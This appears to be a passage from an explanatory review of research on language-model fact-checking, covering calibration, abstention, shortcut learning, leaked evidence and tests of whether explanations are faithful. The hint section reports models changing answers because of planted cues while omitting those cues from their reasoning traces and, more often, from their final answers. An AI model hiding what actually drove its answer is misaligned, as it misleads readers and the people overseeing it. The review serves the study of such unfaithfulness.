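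Many commercial models do not expose the internals that CLUE needs, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence in words or numbers. This statement is itself generated text, written after the answer, and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that stated confidence was systematically too high on three fact-checking datasets. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the scientific claims in the SciFact dataset, the calibration error was 23.5 percentage points. Combining a measure of the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points.

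*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) reports much smaller errors for GPT-5.4 on 95 claims: 2.2 points without tools and 1.0 with web search. But the model with web search got only two claims wrong, so it could have done about as well by stating 98% confidence every time. Good calibration on easy claims is also weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones. In tests that went beyond fact-checking, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

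A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models in *ConfidenceBench* and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with calibrated confidence.

### "Not enough information" as an answer

A system can also decline to decide, which researchers call abstention. This differs from a verdict with low certainty, because a model can be confident that the evidence does not settle the claim. If it gives "not enough information" a probability of 0.95, for example, its entropy is low. A reader cannot tell from this answer alone whether no good evidence exists, the search missed it, or the system failed to use it, as in Pavlíček and colleagues' tests.

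In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models typically chose the label for insufficient evidence for fewer than 10% of claims, though few claims in that test called for it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research on question answering in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient. They were also often right without sufficient text, because they answered from memory. A correct verdict reached when evidence was withheld is therefore hard to score, because the evidence the reader sees does not support it.

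Abstention helps if the system declines mostly the claims it would have got wrong. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had six models abstain on scientific claims when their confidence was low, which substantially reduced errors among the claims they still answered. Yang's results are less encouraging. Yang built an agent on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain", and it did so for 6 of the 95 claims. It got 87 of the remaining 89 right (97.8%) and 2 wrong. The same model with ordinary web search answered all 95 and also got 2 wrong. The agent therefore left six claims for a person to check without making fewer mistakes, although the test is too small to settle whether abstention helps.

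Training can also teach a model the wrong meaning of "not enough information". FEVER records no evidence for claims with this label, so developers have to choose what text to pair with them. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, compared several choices using scientific claims. When they trained a small network, DeBERTa, with a fixed placeholder in place of evidence, it identified such cases perfectly in testing. However, it recognised none of 54 claims paired with on-topic passages that human annotators had judged insufficient. Training with unrelated passages raised the figure to 22%, and training with closely related but insufficient passages raised it to 69%.

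When it made these mistakes, the network trained on placeholders gave "not enough information" an average probability of only 0.013 and divided the rest between "supported" and "refuted". Qiu and colleagues attribute false "supported" verdicts of this kind to words that the claim and passage share. A CLUE-style explanation might then cite those same words as agreement, giving the reader a reason to trust the false verdict.

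## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that moved the model

Researchers cannot observe a network's real reasons, so they make a change, predict what would happen if the model's explanation were faithful, and run the model again to check. In the three main tests, they insert a word into the input, plant a hint about the answer, or damage the reasoning trace (the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer). All three tests come from tasks other than fact-checking, so their failure rates do not measure how often fact-checkers fail.

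### Inserting a word that changes the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that the developers of G-Tex and CLUE later adapted. In one example, a model is given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and has to decide whether it follows that he is "a tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral", since not all men are tall. When "blue" is added before "suit", the model switches to "contradiction", with the explanation that a man is not a tall person. This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

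To find suitable words, Atanasova and colleagues tried random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a second network to propose insertions that would change the label. They tested small T5 networks on e-SNLI's sentence pairs and on two sets of commonsense questions. Using both methods, they found an unfaithful explanation for 31 to 37% of the e-SNLI inputs and 43 to 59% of the commonsense questions. These are percentages of all inputs, including the many whose label no insertion changed. Among the e-SNLI inputs whose label did change, about half of the explanations left out the inserted word. A longer search would find more unfaithful explanations, so neither figure is an overall rate of unfaithfulness.

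In one of the four arrangements, one network wrote the explanation first and a separate network used it to choose the label, so the explanation could influence that choice. This arrangement had the worst single result, 59% on one of the commonsense sets, but no arrangement was consistently better than the others.

A second test builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives it the same label. One model explained a "neutral" label by stating that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. Atanasova and colleagues could build such inputs for 39 to 45% of the e-SNLI cases, and roughly a fifth of those inputs got a different label.

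An unfaithful explanation can easily pass the inserted-word test. An explanation that copies the whole input will always contain the inserted word, and one that mentions "blue" may still misdescribe how that word affected the prediction. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, because the inserted word might change the prediction by shifting the network's focus to other words, although Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare.

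Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make the more basic objection that such tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they compare one of its outputs with another. A model could be consistent while computing its label and its explanation in unrelated ways. Their own measure calculates each input word's Shapley value for the answer and for the explanation, then compares the two sets. This comes closer to measuring the model's computation, but two outputs can depend on the same words for different reasons.

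### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their reasoning traces. Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

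Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as influential and checked the trace:

acknowledgement rate = influential hints that the trace acknowledges / all influential hints

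Across 10,276 such cases the rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint and on which of two methods Young used to check the traces. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, software accepted any trace with a telltale word such as "professor", and three language models judged the rest.

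| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

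A trace that mentions the professor and then presents an independent derivation passes the second method but may fail the first, which probably explains much of the gap in the second row. The ranking of the models also changes between the two methods, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B is first by one method and seventh by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think is third and ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, while Chen and colleagues reported 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model.

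Some of the unacknowledged hints may also have had no influence. A model that is unsure about a hard question can choose the hinted option by chance, and a trace that omits the hint is then accurate. This would matter most for the first hint in the table, which counted as influential in only about 11% of runs.

Where a reader looks makes a larger difference than any of this. Young searched for keywords separately in the trace and in the final answer that a user would read. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A fact-checking service that publishes only the final justification could therefore omit the part of the output where an outside influence is visible.

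### Cutting short or corrupting the trace

The third test asks whether the answer depends on the trace at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, damaged traces in four ways:

- Early answering: cut the trace off partway and make the model answer immediately.
- Adding a mistake: put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
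- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning and let the model write the rest again.
- Filler: replace the trace with meaningless symbols, such as rows of dots.

If the model uses the content of the trace, its answer should often change in every test except paraphrasing. Lanham and colleagues found that the answer depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and very little in others. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, which makes it unlikely that the exact wording carries hidden information. The filler test suggested that a trace does more than give the model extra time to compute.

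To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without its trace. This measure takes less computation than the early-answering and added-mistake tests and predicted their results well. On most tasks, larger models gave the same answer more often, and the researchers concluded that models produce less faithful reasoning as they become larger and more capable. Models also gave the same answer more often on easier addition problems.

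Bentham and colleagues (2024) checked this on other model families in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. The trend began at 13 billion parameters in the original study but below 7 billion for Llama 2. After they normalised the measure, it correlated so closely with accuracy that they doubt it captures faithfulness.

When faithfulness is measured by how often a model's answer changes without its reasoning trace, more accurate models will tend to look less faithful simply because they are right more often. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly with a trace and 95% without one. At most 10% of the questions can have gone wrong in either condition, so the two sets of answers must agree on at least 90%, whatever the trace contributed. For a model that is right 60% of the time in both conditions, the guaranteed agreement is only 20%.

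The size effect shows that larger models need the written trace less often. Neither it nor the hint test supports the claim that their traces misreport the reasons. Young found that size accounted for only 7% of the variation in acknowledgement (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and within the OLMo family the larger model did better than the smaller one. The models also differ in training, which could hide a weak effect of size.

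### What changes when the task is fact-checking

Of the datasets in these experiments, e-SNLI is the closest to fact-checking, since its three labels correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information. The nearest tests on real claims are CLUE's version of the inserted-word test, which produced weak correlations, and the experiment where Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences a model had cited. The procedures apply to fact-checking better than the percentages do, though each procedure needs some adjustment.

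The inserted word should not change whether the claim is true. Suppose the engineering log supports the claim that the Harrow Street bridge opened in 1931. A tester could change the claim to "The Harrow Street bridge, never a beauty, opened in 1931". If the verdict flips to "refuted" and the justification discusses only the log, the tester has found that the model uses "never" as a shortcut.

The difficulty with hints is that the most natural one, another fact-checker's verdict, is also legitimate evidence. A system that reads "Factually Inaccurate" in the second windmill passage and returns "False" has done nothing wrong, but its justification should attribute the verdict to the other fact-checker. An experiment by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, cited by Young, gives some reason to expect that it won't. DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones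 less than 2% of the time, and another outlet's correct verdict is a helpful hint.

Corrupting the trace is the hardest test to transfer, because the evidence stays in the prompt, where the system can still consult it. Suppose a tester changes the line "the log records an eleven-week closure" in the trace to "the log records no closure", and the system still refutes the claim that the bridge never closed. The system may have relied on the word "never", or it may have gone back to the log and ignored the false line, as a careful checker would. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to change the log as well.

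### Testing the tests

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, a May 2026 paper by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva, reaches the conclusion in its title by testing the metrics on reasoning traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. This is known because, as Sun describes it, the model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. Part of the paper's benchmark, BonaFide, uses questions with a hint that points to a wrong answer and keeps only the traces that end in that answer. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if it omits the hint or makes up another source for the answer.

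Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried early answering on 1,016 of these traces. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, was 0.54 with one model and 0.52 with another, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test did better on two other question sets with labels from human experts, reaching about 0.7 with one of the models.

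The poor result on BonaFide counts against using early answering as a general detector of unfaithful traces. It is not surprising, because a trace that invents a source for the hinted answer may be what commits the model to that answer. Cutting the trace short will then change the answer even though the stated source is false. The experiment is also a flawed check on the original test, because ten models wrote the traces but Wang and colleagues had two small models read them. The scores therefore measure how those two models responded to the text.

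Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that a single score mixes together. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer:

- sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low
- completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- necessity: changing the trace changes the answer

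Sufficiency here applies to the trace, whereas for highlights it applied to the marked words. A trace can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a trace that omits a decisive hint is incomplete, even if removing the trace would change the answer.

Jia and colleagues then compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. One measure of necessity, similar to early answering, blocks the model's access to its trace and records how much the answer's probabilities change. It ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gradient-based measures ranked them correctly, but with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

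If the tests all measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several traces, scored them with one test, and trained the model to favour the best-scoring traces. They then evaluated the trained model with the other tests.

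Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved results on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second, compared with about 36 expected if the tests were unrelated. For some pairs, training on one test worsened results on the other. When Sun and colleagues trained models to change their answers after an added mistake, the models did worse on paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases. This makes some sense, because models do well on the mistake test by changing their answers when the trace changes, and on the paraphrasing test by keeping them the same.

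Sun and colleagues also used a test that alters the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the trace, then checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the others more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. However, they cite later work in which unlearning irrelevant content also changed the scores considerably, so the test may partly detect general damage to the model. They state that no gold standard exists and that their experiment measures agreement between tests, not whether any of them is valid. A better score on one test therefore doesn't establish that a model's traces are more faithful.

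### Which steps mattered

A reader of a trace naturally picks out the step that seems to settle the matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how often such a choice would be right. They took mathematics problems, stopped the trace after each step, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The importance of a step is how much it raises the chance of ending at the original answer:

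importance of a step = share of continuations reaching that answer after the step − share before it

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice considered, in similar-looking sentences, that it might have made an error. The first sentence left the chance of reaching its final answer unchanged. The second, which led it to a wrong sign in the coordinates of one point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

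Steps that clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, at about 2% of all steps for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Language models that read the traces were poor at finding these steps. Du and colleagues then trained critics to find them and looked at the 0.5% of steps each critic ranked highest. Of those, 55 to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16% were when it was right. A human reader might do better, but the trained critics' failure suggests that much of the information needed to identify important steps is not in the text.

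Reasoning steps mattered less when the prompt contained a suggested answer. On 100 moral dilemmas, 15% of the traces with a suggestion had at least one important step, compared with 58% of the ordinary traces. The suggestion had largely determined the outcome before the reasoning began.

Du and colleagues point out a limit of the measure. If a model always gets a calculation right, no step raises its chance of success, even though the answer depends on the steps. The same limit weakens one of their own conclusions. Larger models more often had a high chance of success from the first step, which Du and colleagues take to mean that those problems were effectively solved before the response began. But each of the 50 continuations contained its own reasoning. The result shows that larger models reach the right answer more reliably, but it does not show whether they could have reached it without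 writing anything.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

Another approach examines a network's activations instead of the text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the input, such as whether a claim is true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging a claim using only a model, without search or evidence. Its nine datasets include real claims from AVeriTeC and the multilingual X-Fact.

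Their own probe, INTRA, works in three steps:

1. At each layer in the middle third of the network, average the activations for the claim's words, with learned weights that favour the informative ones.
2. Apply a classifier to each average: p(layer) = σ(W · average), where W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Put the layers' results on a common scale and combine them in a weighted sum.

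Vazhentsev and colleagues scored each method by ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing gives 50. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, INTRA averaged 77.7, the same as asking that model for a score after showing it five search results, but INTRA took about a twentieth of the computing time. Across all three models in the study, INTRA averaged 73.3, compared with 72.0 for asking the models directly without search and 77.5 with it. The probe therefore extracted only slightly more than asking the models without search did. The much larger GPT-4.1 reached 84.0 without search.

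Several older probes performed inconsistently across models or datasets. One scored 71.1 on Llama 3.1 but 53.0, barely above guessing, on Ministral, a model of the same size. Another did well on the data its developers introduced it with and poorly elsewhere. Such a probe has probably learned a shortcut too, based on how true sentences in one dataset are phrased.

Wang and colleagues' method, VERITAS, applies the same idea to reasoning traces. It assesses whether a trace is faithful, not whether a claim is true. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later output, and uses this to translate the activations into words the model is disposed to produce. Wang and colleagues compare pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, to find the words that distinguish them. On BonaFide, these include "text", "provided"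 and "assess". A simple classifier then scores a new trace by how strongly such words show up at each layer and stage of the trace.

Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 with Qwen3 and 0.74 with Llama 3.1, both about nine points above the best alternative. It did best on BonaFide (0.85 and 0.88) and worst on biomedical questions (0.64 and 0.62). Outside BonaFide, the labels come from experts who read the traces. The experts agreed closely, but that does not make their labels correct if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot recognise faithfulness by reading. Because the activations generally come from a second model that reads a finished trace, VERITAS mostly detects how unfaithful text affects that second model. It could still help flag unfaithful traces, but it does not record the computation that produced the answer.

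Suppose a reliable probe, run on the windmill claim without either passage, rated the claim as very probably false. That would suggest that Qwen2.5 had stored enough information to reach its verdict without the passages. It would not establish that the model had used this information, since a network can hold information that plays no part in a particular output. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the activations that encode it and see whether the verdict changed.

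Even then, the reader of the fact-check would have only a number. If a justification cites a payback time of three years, the reader can compare it with the source passage and reject it if the figure is misquoted. A score of 0.9 for "false" gives the reader no source to check or reasoning step to dispute. The score would be the same whether the model had learned sound engineering data, a popular rebuttal of the meme, or a tendency to rate sentences containing "never" as false.

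## Right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often using the same few words. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) reports that BERT, trained on FEVER's claims without any evidence, labelled 61.7% of unseen claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system that did read the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

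To find the cause, Schuster and colleagues looked for pairs of neighbouring words that were both common and strongly tied to one label:

score of a phrase for a label = p(phrase, label) × log( p(label | phrase) / p(label) )

The first factor favours frequent phrases, and the second favours phrases that make the label more likely than usual. "Did not" ranked highest for "refuted", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. For "yet to", "failed to" and "unable to", the share was 88 to 90%. The network that refuted the Harrow Street bridge claim because of the word "never" would have learned this kind of pattern.

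BERT's accuracy might instead have come from facts in its training text, which included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the informed representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from the wording of the claims.

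### A test set in which the claim gives nothing away

To remove this advantage, Schuster and colleagues took an existing pair of claim and evidence and wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact. They then swapped the evidence between the two pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | supported | refuted |
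| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | refuted | supported |

In the balanced test set, every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label, so a system that reads only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than 50%. On this set, NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% and BERT's from 86.2% to 58.3%.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in performance. The newly written evidence is false in the real world, so a network that had stored Tim Roth's nationality could also err by relying on that stored fact. In either case, the network failed to follow the evidence it was given.

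The first remedy was to give some training examples more weight. Each example counts 1 + α times, and an optimiser chooses the values of α so that no phrase is strongly associated with one label. For example, a supported claim containing "did not" counts for more than a refuted one. After reweighting, refuted claims accounted for 35% of the occurrences of "did not", down from 83% and close to an even split among three labels. BERT's accuracy rose only from 58.3% to 61.6% on the balanced set and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary FEVER claims.

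*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a later method that did better. It combines the main network's predictions with those of a claim-only network during training, so the main network gains little from learning to predict the verdict from the claim alone. This raised accuracy on the balanced set by 9.8 points, to about 66%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only network with a small, weak one, so developers don't need to know the shortcut in advance. Its gain was smaller, from 55.1% to 60.0%, and accuracy on ordinary claims fell by 3.6 points. On the balanced set, all of these systems remained far below the 80% or more they reached on FEVER itself.

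Systems can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons on claims that people actually made. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compared RoBERTa networks trained with and without the text that accompanies each claim. On FEVER, the network scored 88.9% with the text and 61.5% without it, but on two datasets of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better without the text. For those two datasets, an explanation that pointed to the text would direct the reader to material that made the network perform worse.

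### Verdicts on evidence that does not settle the claim

A system that relies on the claim's wording should keep its verdict when decisive evidence disappears. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, tested this by deleting whole sentences, or parts of sentences that grammar does not require, so that the remaining text still read naturally. These examples come from FEVER:

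| What they deleted | Claim | Missing from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967 | the sentence dating Pink Floyd to 1965 |
| Prepositional phrase | Arthur Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005 | "in 1935" |
| Noun modifier | *Vedam* is a drama film | "drama" |
| Adjective | Christa McAuliffe taught social studies | "social" |
| Adverb | Richard Rutowski heavily revised a screenplay | "heavily" |
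| Number | Efraim Diveroli received a federal prison sentence | "four", from "four years" |
| Part of a date | *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001 | "2011" |
| Subordinate clause | North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978 | "which existed from 1945 to 1976" |

Evidence can still support a claim after a deletion, as the Diveroli evidence does without "four". Atanasova and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the remaining evidence was enough. They started from claims that the neural networks BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all labelled correctly with the full evidence.

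In 1,000 cases, all three networks classified the shortened evidence as sufficient, and the annotators disagreed with them in 430. In another 1,000, all three classified it as insufficient, and the annotators agreed in 972. The networks therefore often failed to detect missing information, but rarely flagged evidence that was sufficient. They detected the omission in 63% of cases where part of a date was missing, but in only 21% where an adverb was. The networks did worst on HoVer, whose claims require several linked facts. In 156 of the 200 HoVer cases where all three classified evidence with a missing sentence as sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient.

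Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the cause could be patterns in the claims or facts the networks had stored before they were trained on the dataset. Their experiment cannot separate the two. In both cases, a justification that cites the remaining text relies on something that does not establish the verdict, even if the verdict is correct.

Training on shortened evidence labelled "not enough information" improved recognition of gaps in the evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points. Unlike Schuster and colleagues' reweighting, it also slightly improved ordinary fact-checking.

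Language models can lose the ability to recognise insufficient evidence through training. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of their 54 on-topic but insufficient passages when prompted without extra training, but 1% after training with a fixed placeholder in place of missing evidence. Part of its initial success came from overusing the label for insufficient evidence, which it gave to 45% of all test claims when about 35% deserved it.

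### Evidence that already contains the verdict

PolitiFact once checked a claim that making Covid-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. No reliable source had reported that vaccine production would spare sharks, because nobody had reason to write it. The fact-checkers instead refuted the claim's assumption that the vaccines relied on squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that such cases are typical. They took 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on material such as images and scam pages. Of the other 75, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. A system that searches for contradicting text is suited to these 20. Fact-checkers had refuted another 35 by attacking the reasoning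 or source behind the claim, and 14 by showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical article. For most of the rest, they reported that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim.

Once fact-checkers publish an article refuting a claim, that article is direct counter-evidence. A system later tested on the claim can find the article, or a page repeating its conclusion, and copy the verdict. Glockner and colleagues call such evidence leaked. In MultiFC, which pairs real claims with Google results, they detected it for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. When they checked 100 of the remaining claims by hand, they found leaked evidence for 32.

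They also trained BERT on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims. It labelled 59.3% of the claims with leaked evidence correctly but only 25.9% of the others. Given only the search results, it scored 51.3% overall, against 51.9% when it was also given the claim. BERT could not compare the claim with the evidence without the claim, so it had largely learned to recognise other people's verdicts in the search results.

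Glockner and colleagues argue that a system's success on old claims, where it can use an existing fact-check, does not predict its success on new ones. They do not object to using the fact-check when an old claim resurfaces. Their analysis covers only 75 claims from two American sites, so the share of claims that can be refuted directly may differ elsewhere, but the problem clearly affects the windmill claim. Both of its passages give a fact-checker's conclusion, and neither would have been available when the meme first appeared, so the correct verdict is little evidence of how the system would have handled the meme then.

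### Verdicts from memory

A language model can also reach a verdict from its parametric knowledge, which appears in neither the claim nor the evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave 500 AVeriTeC claims to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without any search results. For each claim, they asked for a verdict and for three questions and answers that would help verify it. The model answered "not enough evidence" to 47% of the claims and gave another verdict on the rest. It wrote the answers to its own questions from memory, though they had the form of evidence.

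Bakke and Heggelund compared these verdicts with those of HerO, a full system that gives the same model retrieved documents. HerO answered "not enough evidence" to only 2.4% of claims, and the two agreed on just 31% of verdicts. When the model refuted a claim from memory, HerO also refuted it 81% of the time, but HerO refuted two thirds of all claims. Retrieval changed many verdicts, but this comparison does not show whether the model used the documents' content or just became less likely to answer "not enough evidence".

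Memory also affects which documents HerO finds. The model first writes an imaginary fact-check of the claim, and HerO searches for text that resembles it. Bakke and Heggelund had the model write one version supporting each claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides. Of all the documents found using the supporting or refuting versions, only 42% were found using both. The model also sometimes refused to write in support of a claim it treated as false, which biased the search towards refutation. A reader who sees only the retrieved documents cannot tell that this has happened.

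The final verdicts changed little even though the documents differed. This could mean that the system found enough good evidence each time or, more worryingly, that the verdicts hardly depended on the evidence. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

How much evidence adds depends on the claims. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five models to choose between "supports" and "refutes", first from the claim alone and then with the annotated evidence:

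| Model | Dataset | Claim alone | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | FEVEROUS | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HOVER | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ClimateFEVER | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | FEVEROUS | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | HOVER | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | ClimateFEVER | 0.82 | 0.85 |

When models gave the right verdict with good evidence on ClimateFEVER, they usually got the same claims right without it, so such verdicts are poor proof that the evidence mattered. However, the models' accuracy on this dataset overstates their knowledge. The reported results imply that about seven in ten claims share one label, so a system could score about 0.7 by always choosing it.

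Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar contrast with a small model, Phi-4-mini. Search barely changed its score on simple statements about cities (96 out of 100 without search, 95 with it) but raised its score on AVeriTeC's real claims from 53 to 72.

### When memory and evidence disagree

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on conflicts between a model's answer from memory and the evidence it receives. They first asked for a verdict several times without evidence, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same one. They then supplied accurate evidence if that verdict was wrong, and evidence that GPT-4o had falsified if it was right.

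When given accurate evidence, models that had been confident and wrong switched to the right verdict only 25 to 44% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors, compared with 67% of its unsure ones. A justification written around accurate evidence may therefore accompany a verdict that the evidence contradicts.

In the opposite test, DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts despite the falsified evidence, whereas Llama3-8B kept 30%. Sun and colleagues count keeping a correct verdict as a success, which it is for accuracy. It is a problem for explanation, because the evidence shown contradicts the verdict, which actually rests on knowledge stored in the model's weights. It would even be an error under FEVER's rules, which require annotators to set aside what they already know. Developers have to decide whether a system should report what is true or what the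 evidence establishes, and readers need to know which it reports.

### New claims that models can already answer

Researchers often try to rule out memory by testing models on claims published after their training data ends. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how well this works. They call a claim contaminated for a model if the model can produce, from memory, much the same evidence that human fact-checkers used. Their procedure has three steps:

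1. The model writes a fact-check of the claim without searching.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the separate pieces of evidence from this text and from the published human fact-check.
3. An algorithm pairs the pieces one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible.

contamination score = total similarity of the matched pairs / number of pieces in the human fact-check

Suppose the human fact-check has four pieces of evidence and the model produces three, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 to their best matches. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.625. He and colleagues used three similarity measures, one based on shared words and two on meaning. They flagged a claim if its score was at least 0.25 on the first measure and at least 0.6 on both of the others.

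They applied this to 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. The share of flagged claims ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It was 23.0% even for GPT-4o-mini, whose knowledge ends in October 2023 and which therefore cannot have memorised the fact-checks. New claims are often about older facts. For example, one claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model needs only his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30, to see that he could not serve.

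He and colleagues then gave each model web search and compared its verdicts on flagged and unflagged claims. All six models did better on the flagged ones. The largest gap in macro-F1 was 11.3 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash, while the gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on unflagged ones. On the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model, no model reached a macro-F1 of 56%.

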